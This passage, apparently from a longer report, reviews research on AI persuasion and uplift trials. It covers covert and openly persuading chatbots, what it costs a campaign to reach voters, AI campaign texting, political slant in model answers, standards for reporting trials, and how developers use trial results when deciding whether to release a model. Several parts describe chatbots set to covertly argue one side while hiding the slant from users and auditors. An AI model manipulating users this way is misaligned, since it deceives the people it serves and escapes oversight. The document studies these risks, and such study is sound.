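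Covert argument differs from open argument in more than exposure, because a covert chatbot has to answer the user's question first and may have room for only a sentence or two of its own case. That is more likely to have weakened the chatbot than secrecy itself, which probably had little to do with it, since people are no easier to persuade when they know a chatbot's aim. Disclosing the aim halved the effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. In *Just the Facts* (2026), where an AI argued against conspiracy theories, telling participants that it would try to persuade them made no detectable difference (the estimated effect was 1.8 points weaker, with an interval from 6.1 points weaker to 2.5 stronger).

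Different instructions might also have made the covert chatbot more persuasive. An experimenter could test this by adding a group that has to discuss the policy with the covert chatbot. If that group's opinions moved by 20 points, lack of opportunity would explain the small effect in everyday use. A shift of only 2 points would mean that the instructions were too weak or that covert argument is less effective.

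Eight weeks may be too short to measure how far small effects build up, depending on how much of the change lasts. If the chatbot gives its users an equal push every week and 80% of the accumulated change survives each week, which matches the roughly 40% that remained after a month in 2025, the total after eight weeks would be 83% of its maximum. A 1-point effect at eight weeks would then grow to only 1.2 points after a year. If 15% of each push never faded, in line with the follow-up to the 2026 debating experiments, the same effect would grow to about 2.7 points. The pushes could also weaken as the arguments became repetitive.

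Even a 1-point shift could matter with a large enough audience. Among 50 million users, it would be a net change of 500,000 people on a policy question. To achieve this, a campaign would need either help from the company that runs the chatbot or secret control over the chatbot, and would have to keep users and auditors from noticing the slant.

### The cost of reaching a voter

A campaign without its own popular chatbot has to find people to talk to. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates what this costs. It draws on the political scientist John Zaller's argument that people must receive a message before they can accept or reject it. Survey experiments measure only acceptance, because researchers arrange for everyone to receive the message.

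In the first survey experiment, a chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each immediately raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay lower university fees by about 13 percentage points. A month later, support was still about 5 points higher in both groups. To measure the cost of getting people to chat, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta inviting people to talk to the chatbot, first without pay and then for $1. They also calculated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific, a platform for paid survey participants.

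| Route | Cost per view or chat | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chat, through a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chat, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chat, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

Each figure in the last column is the cost of a view or chat divided by the chance that it persuades someone. For the unpaid Meta advertisement, this is $3.68 / 0.05, or about $74.

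The chatbot's apparent advantage comes entirely from the assumed effects. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain on YouTube, where people may not pay attention. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers assumed that the video would keep 1% of its effect and that the chatbot would keep all of its own. They acknowledge that this may overstate the chatbot's effect.

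With the median answer, the advertisement would cost about $7 per person persuaded, and every chatbot route would cost more even if it kept its full effect. The Prolific route is cheaper than the advertisement only if the advertisement keeps less than about 2.1% of its survey effect, and the unpaid Meta route only if it keeps less than about 1.4%. If both methods lost the same proportion of their effect, the chatbot would cost 48 to 74 times as much per person persuaded, which is the ratio of the cost of a chat to the cost of a view.

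Equal discounts may understate the chatbot's effect, since people who choose to chat are at least paying attention. But Chen and colleagues found from the transcripts that people recruited through Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those recruited through Meta. The survey effect may therefore be too high for the Meta groups.

Newer models compare better with advertisements, but not by enough to reverse this calculation. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, an AI chat was about 1.5 times as persuasive as an advertisement on the question of university fees. With equal discounts, the chatbot would still be 32 to 49 times as expensive as the advertisement.

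Recruitment also limits how far a campaign can expand. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million adults would persuade about 57,000. These figures count changes of opinion on one policy, although the researchers sometimes call them votes. Someone can change their mind about university fees without changing how they vote.

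A company whose chatbot already has millions of users pays nothing extra to reach them. Chen and colleagues also expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust them, so a chatbot that people use every day would be more persuasive than one they meet through an advertisement.

### Messages that reach people unasked

Ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, some campaigns also used AI to start text conversations with voters. A partner at one Democratic firm told CBS News, in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, that the firm had sent over 3 million messages, leading to more than 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 for every 100 messages. In another campaign that Tadepalli describes, 1.7% of targeted voters responded, and 10% to 20% of them stayed engaged for an hour or more.

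If each of the 35,000 conversations moved opinion by 21 points, the average effect would be about 0.25 points per message sent. That is a quarter of the covert chatbot's effect per person, even though 21 points is a very large effect for one conversation. The estimate is also probably too high, because people can stop replying whenever they like and those who reply may already support the candidate. The Zurich researchers had a much easier audience, since posters on r/ChangeMyView were inviting others to argue with them.

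People may also resent campaigns that use AI to persuade them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) describes a survey experiment in which people in the United States and Britain imagined a message from a campaign. It reports that they reacted less favorably when the campaign used AI and, separately, when it tried to persuade them. Reactions to an imagined message are weak evidence of reactions to a real one, but the result suggests that a campaign could lose goodwill among the many people it contacts while persuading very few.

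Election results are a poor measure of these messages' effect. Tadepalli points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This counts against a large, hidden swing caused by AI advertising, but a small swing could easily have gone unnoticed among the many other things that affect an election. Most of the spending also went to advertisements rather than conversations.

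Covert foreign campaigns appear to have had trouble finding an audience. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the midterms*, the analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from their own circles. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, warned that some operations may not have come to light. Simon (2026) argues more generally in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that it is harder to get people's attention than to be persuasive. The response rates to campaign texts support this.

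A campaign could measure its effect by randomly choosing which voters receive texts and surveying everyone afterwards. But if the average effect were 0.25 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, it would need survey answers from roughly 600,000 people per group. A more practical design sends everyone the same neutral opening message, then randomly gives each person who replies either a persuasive conversation or one about another subject. The response rate gives the share of voters who would be exposed to persuasion, and comparing the two groups gives the effect on them.

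### Influence without an attempt to persuade

Both groups in the eight-week comparison used a chatbot, so the 1-point difference does not measure any influence that ordinary chatbots have on their users. A model's usual answers may favour one side even if nobody instructed it to persuade.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which people talked to a model that either answered naturally or had instructions to argue for one side. The pooled estimate was a shift of 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position, but it came from the instructed conversations. Natural answers had no detectable effect, and the interval excluded the smallest effect that the researchers had said in advance would interest them. This is good evidence that a slant in a model's answers need not change people's minds in one conversation, but the experiment didn't test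 months of use.

An AI may influence people more when it helps with a task than when it answers a question. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports on a study in *Science Advances* in which 2,500 people consulted an AI while writing about issues such as the death penalty and fracking. The researchers had set the AI to favour one side, and participants' own views moved towards that side. The AI influenced people more than similar suggestions shown as static text did. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

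The warnings may have failed because people who write with an AI's help treat the argument as their own, whereas people who argue with a chatbot can consider its claims without adopting them. The participants had not asked to be persuaded, which makes the study closer to everyday use than an assigned debate. But the researchers chose the bias and the topics, so the study estimates what a slanted writing assistant could do. Exposure to the AI was again part of the task.

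The Princeton audit measured the slant of ChatGPT's answers in real accounts. After the election, 167 people each sent ChatGPT the same political questions four times, twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated every answer from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans). CITP Blog reports that memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.08 standard deviations, a shift that could be due to chance (p = 0.07), compared with 0.10 before the election. Direct recommendations were rare with memory on or off. ChatGPT named one candidate as the better choice in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice before the election and in 34 of 616 afterwards, when participants asked whom they should have voted for.

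Most of those recommendations favoured Democrats, but memory did not make them more common. The personalised slant gives people a little more of what they already believe, whereas the covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment did the opposite. If the slant has any effect, it would move Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, and the average opinion might not change. An experiment would therefore have to measure the distance between the parties. For example, it could turn memory off for a random half of its participants for several months and compare how far apart Democrats and Republicans end up in each half.

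## Reporting results and using them in decisions

The meaning of a finding that AI didn't help novices depends on whether they had an unrestricted model for eight weeks or a public chatbot for an hour. Companies use such findings to decide which models to release and with what safeguards, so the report of a trial has to include which model participants used, how it was restricted, and how long they had it.

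### What readers need to know

Medical researchers have had a common standard for reporting randomised trials since 1996, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials (CONSORT). The latest checklist, CONSORT (2025), has 30 items. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* explains that the checklist is meant to ensure that readers do not have to guess what the researchers did. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* reports that the revision added seven items, including one on how others can get the anonymised data and analysis code.

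Several checklist items would prevent common misunderstandings about AI. For yes-or-no outcomes, for example, researchers must report both the absolute and the relative effect, because "AI doubled the success rate" could describe a rise from 1% to 2% or from 30% to 60%. They must also describe the treatment participants received, which may differ from the planned one. But the checklist has no item on model versions or safeguards. Kelly and colleagues fill some of these gaps in the 33 guidelines they published in May 2026. They recommend that researchers share their prompts, track who actually used AI, and state where readers should not apply the findings.

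Nobody has yet tested whether following these guidelines improves research, and one of them is debatable. Kelly and colleagues recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for new claims about AI's effects, to reduce false positives. Hong and colleagues planned the Active Site biology trial to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect they expected. With a one-sided threshold of 0.005, that chance would have been about 66%, and raising it back to 90% would have required about 125 people per group instead of 75. The stricter threshold makes sense for a scientific claim that AI has an effect, but it is less suitable for deciding whether to add safeguards, because missing a real danger may do more harm than a false alarm.

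The checklist below combines the most important items from both standards, with the answers that Hong and colleagues gave for their trial.

| What to report | The Active Site trial |
|---|---|
| Model versions and dates | Models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from 26 June 2025; GPT-5 added on 7 August, Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August |
| Safeguards | Safety classifiers off |
| What the control group had | Internet, with AI tools and messaging blocked |
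| Who took part | Novices, mostly undergraduates, recruited around Boston |
| Time and training | 39 four-hour sessions, after four hours of training in using AI |
| Main outcome, registered in advance | Success at all three core tasks |
| Changes to the plan | Lower threshold for virus production; different significance test |
| People who left or missed too many sessions | 13 of 77 with AI, 12 of 76 without |
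| Result and uncertainty | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without; ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Who paid and who approved publication | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation; an advisory board |
| Where the result does not apply | Worst-case risk; AI with extra tools |

These details let readers judge whether a change to the plan matters. Hong and colleagues had registered a test that works poorly when very few people succeed, so they replaced it before learning who was in which group. Since fewer people succeeded with AI than without it, neither test could have found a benefit. Readers would have reason to be suspicious if researchers saw the results and then switched to the only test that found an effect.

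Sharing the data matters even when nobody has made a mistake. Kelly and colleagues cite a project in which independent researchers reanalysed data from the social and behavioural sciences. The reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original 74% of the time, but only 34% came close to the original estimate. An uplift estimate may therefore depend heavily on choices that another team would reasonably have made differently.

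### Openness and safety

Some of the information that would let outsiders check a trial could also help someone do harm. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* was published with its code, the data needed to reproduce its results, and 24 sample conversations. A policy of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) prevented the release of the other transcripts. Many contain personal data, and a transcript labelled with how far it changed someone's mind could help train a more persuasive model.

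Both reasons for withholding the transcripts are sound, but withholding them makes the study harder to check. The researchers' explanation for AI's advantage depends on how many checkable claims each side made, which a computer program counted. Outsiders can analyse the published counts, but they can't check most of them against the conversations or look for manipulative tactics.

Other researchers share more selectively. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken persuasion, includes 19 transcripts of only the AI's side, and researchers can request the full versions. Leaving out the participants' words protects their privacy, but someone could still train a model on the AI's most successful arguments if the researchers also published the outcomes. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) withholds the prompts and briefings that could help someone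 build a deceptive model. The researchers consider requests for this material case by case, taking into account the applicant's credentials and purpose. This gives critics a way to check the work, but the researchers they want to criticise decide who gets access.

A ten-member advisory board, with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, assessed the ethical risks of publishing the Active Site trial and then authorised publication. Such a review is reasonable when a report might reveal which steps of making a virus are easier with AI. However, a board that can authorise publication can presumably also refuse it, which might keep an unwelcome result from readers along with the dangerous details. It would be safer to let reviewers remove specific details but not suppress the main result.

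Critics argue that AI developers leave too much out of their reports. Paskov and colleagues write that published uplift studies often omit key details of their methods because of safety concerns, and give Anthropic as an example. Many developers had no trial to describe. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* credited only one of seven companies, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial, though Meta had published its hacking trial in 2024.

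Safety justifies only some of these omissions. Publishing a grading rubric for bioweapon plans could help an attacker by listing the essential steps, but publishing the number of participants, the number who dropped out and the margin of error would not. Developers could publish everything in the checklist above and give the rubric to an outside assessor, who would confirm that it measures what the developer says it does.

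### How results enter release decisions

Developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds and the safeguards a model needs once it crosses them. In a 2025 trial, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Anthropic explains that the control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude. The relevant threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons. According to a summary of the *System card* (2025) that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule this out after the trial and several other tests. It therefore released the model under a stricter set of protections called ASL-3.

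Anthropic could base a decision on this small trial because extra protections were required unless the company could show that Claude Opus 4 was safe enough without them. If safeguards were required only after a statistically significant result, a company could avoid them by running small trials.

Uplift trials are less suited to Anthropic's next threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Uplift trials measure help directly, but to measure substitution, researchers would have to compare teams that include a leading specialist with teams that have AI instead.

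In April 2026, Anthropic described two trials of a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The first tested whether AI helped people write virology protocols. *Section 2*, an outside summary, reports that participants made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Participants made more errors with the newer Opus model than with the older one, which suggests that differences of about one error may be due to chance. In the second trial, participants planned a biological catastrophe. *CB Threat Models*, another summary, reports that graders found no plan that was both credible to carry out and highly dependent on the model's help. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold for new weapons.

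The planning trial's support for that conclusion depends on how many people took part. If ten people tried and none produced such a plan, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). If none of 100 people did, it could be as high as 3%.

The most detailed recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known weapons and kept its existing safeguards against that. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the world-leading specialists needed for new weapons. Biology experts who tried to design attacks with the model gave it a median usefulness score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Of three chemistry experts, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0.

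In another exercise, five biologists each paired with an expert in using AI and planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. The two teams that included plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than the others, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'. Comparing specialists with generalists is the right kind of comparison for the threshold, but five teams were too few to give a clear answer. Even if both specialist teams had come top, that result would occur by chance one time in ten. Seven of the nine participants thought the task impossible without the model, but every team had it, so the exercise could not test that belief or measure what AI added.

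Anthropic's conclusion therefore rests mainly on the experts' opinions and the weaknesses they noticed in the model, such as a lack of new ideas and a tendency to present guesses as facts. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably falls short of the threshold. It objects that fewer than ten experts may have taken part and that Anthropic reported no outside assessment of these risks.

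When Anthropic was unsure whether a model could help with known weapons, it assumed the model could, but when it was unsure about new weapons, it concluded that the model was below the threshold. It still restricted access to some advanced biology in the second case. A developer could make such decisions easier to check by stating before a trial which results would trigger which safeguards.

Anthropic may also skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the state of the art, because it considers the results unlikely to change its assessment. This saves money, but Anthropic must then use cheaper tests to decide which models need a trial, and written tests have predicted laboratory performance poorly.

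The same report describes a test of the model's ability to run online influence campaigns. A version without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of manipulation risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. A persuasion experiment with human participants would be slower but would remove that source of doubt.

### What a trial does not cover

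The Active Site trial does not establish that AI does little to help people make biological weapons, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and tested each task separately. Anthropic's 2025 trial tested the planning of an acquisition but no laboratory work. AI may help at one stage and not the next, so a null result from one trial does not refute a positive result from the other. Neither trial covered chemical weapons. A company deciding whether to release an AI system should list the routes to harm that matter and say which ones nobody has tested.

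An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose 100 novices each have a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task without AI. AI makes no difference to 98 of them but raises the chance to 90% for two who are unusually good at using it. The average rises only from 5% to 6.7%, which a trial the size of Active Site's would almost certainly miss. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk. The 2.6-fold upper limit from their statistical model applies to the average effect on a typical task, so AI might help the most capable attacker by more than that.

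Researchers can estimate the worst case by adding a group with expert help in using the AI, or by studying the participants who gained most. But picking out the best performers afterwards exaggerates AI's effect, because some of them will have been lucky or already skilled. A second trial with the same people would show whether their advantage lasts.

### How quickly results age

The table compares the models in four experiments with the same companies' leading public models in December 2026.

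| Experiment | Newest model tested from one company | Released | Age in December 2026 | That company's leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site biology trial | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 16 months | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| RAND hacking trial | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 16 months | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Google DeepMind manipulation experiments | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 13 months | Gemini 4 |
| Charity donation experiment | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10 months | Claude Fable 5.2 |

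The date for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. In the biology trial, the problem is worse than these ages suggest, because participants did most of their work with older models. GPT-5 became available only for about the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last five days.

Regulators should be quicker to discard old evidence of safety than old evidence of danger. If an old model could persuade people to donate, a newer one probably can too, unless its developer has added safeguards. But a newer model might be able to help novices even if an older one could not. The RAND hacking trial's weak result, for example, was out of date within months, once an AI agent could solve the same challenges with little help from its user.

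Faster testing can only partly solve this. Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten weeks later. The Active Site trial's laboratory sessions alone took eight weeks. A company that relies on a trial could at least name the model it covers and say what would require a new trial, such as a model that makes far fewer of the mistakes that held participants back.

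### Who pays for the trials and who runs them

Researchers who want to test a leading commercial model without safeguards usually need its developer's cooperation, so full independence is hard to achieve. Participants in the Active Site trial used models from three companies, all of them members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the trial. Employees of six AI companies, including those three, helped with the trial's design or operations. The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, each had a representative on the board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues disclosed all of this and reported that the funders had no authority over the design.

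These funders might prefer different results, since AI companies would benefit from evidence that their models are safe and biosecurity groups from evidence of a threat. An independent statistician, blinded assessors and public analysis code also made it hard for anyone to bias the result once the trial had begun. These safeguards give less protection against influence on the design, such as the choice of a task so hard for everyone that AI looks harmless. Nothing suggests that anyone deliberately made the task too hard, and the subject experts and superforecasters who forecast the results also expected more people to succeed.

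Government funding avoids the commercial conflict of interest, but it can leave others. AISI funded the experiments comparing AI with expert persuaders, employed several of the researchers, and set the policy that keeps most of the transcripts private.

Developers that run their own trials can hand parts of the work to outsiders. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, two contractors supplied the participants and the accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Outside grading protects the scoring, but Anthropic still decided what to test and what to publish. Kelly and colleagues recommend stating who had the final say over design, analysis and publication, and disclosing both funding and other support, such as free access to a model.

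An outside assessor with access to the unpublished evidence would be a stronger check. The review of the Mythos 5.1 decision notes that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has already done this for one of Anthropic's broader risk reports, and argues for doing so for every major model. Companies could also pay into a common fund that chooses the researchers, and agree in advance to let them publish anything they find except dangerous details.

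Even independent research can mislead readers if only some trials become public. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners will probably never be published. Developers could list every trial in a public register before it starts, with the sensitive details sealed, so that readers would know which results are missing.
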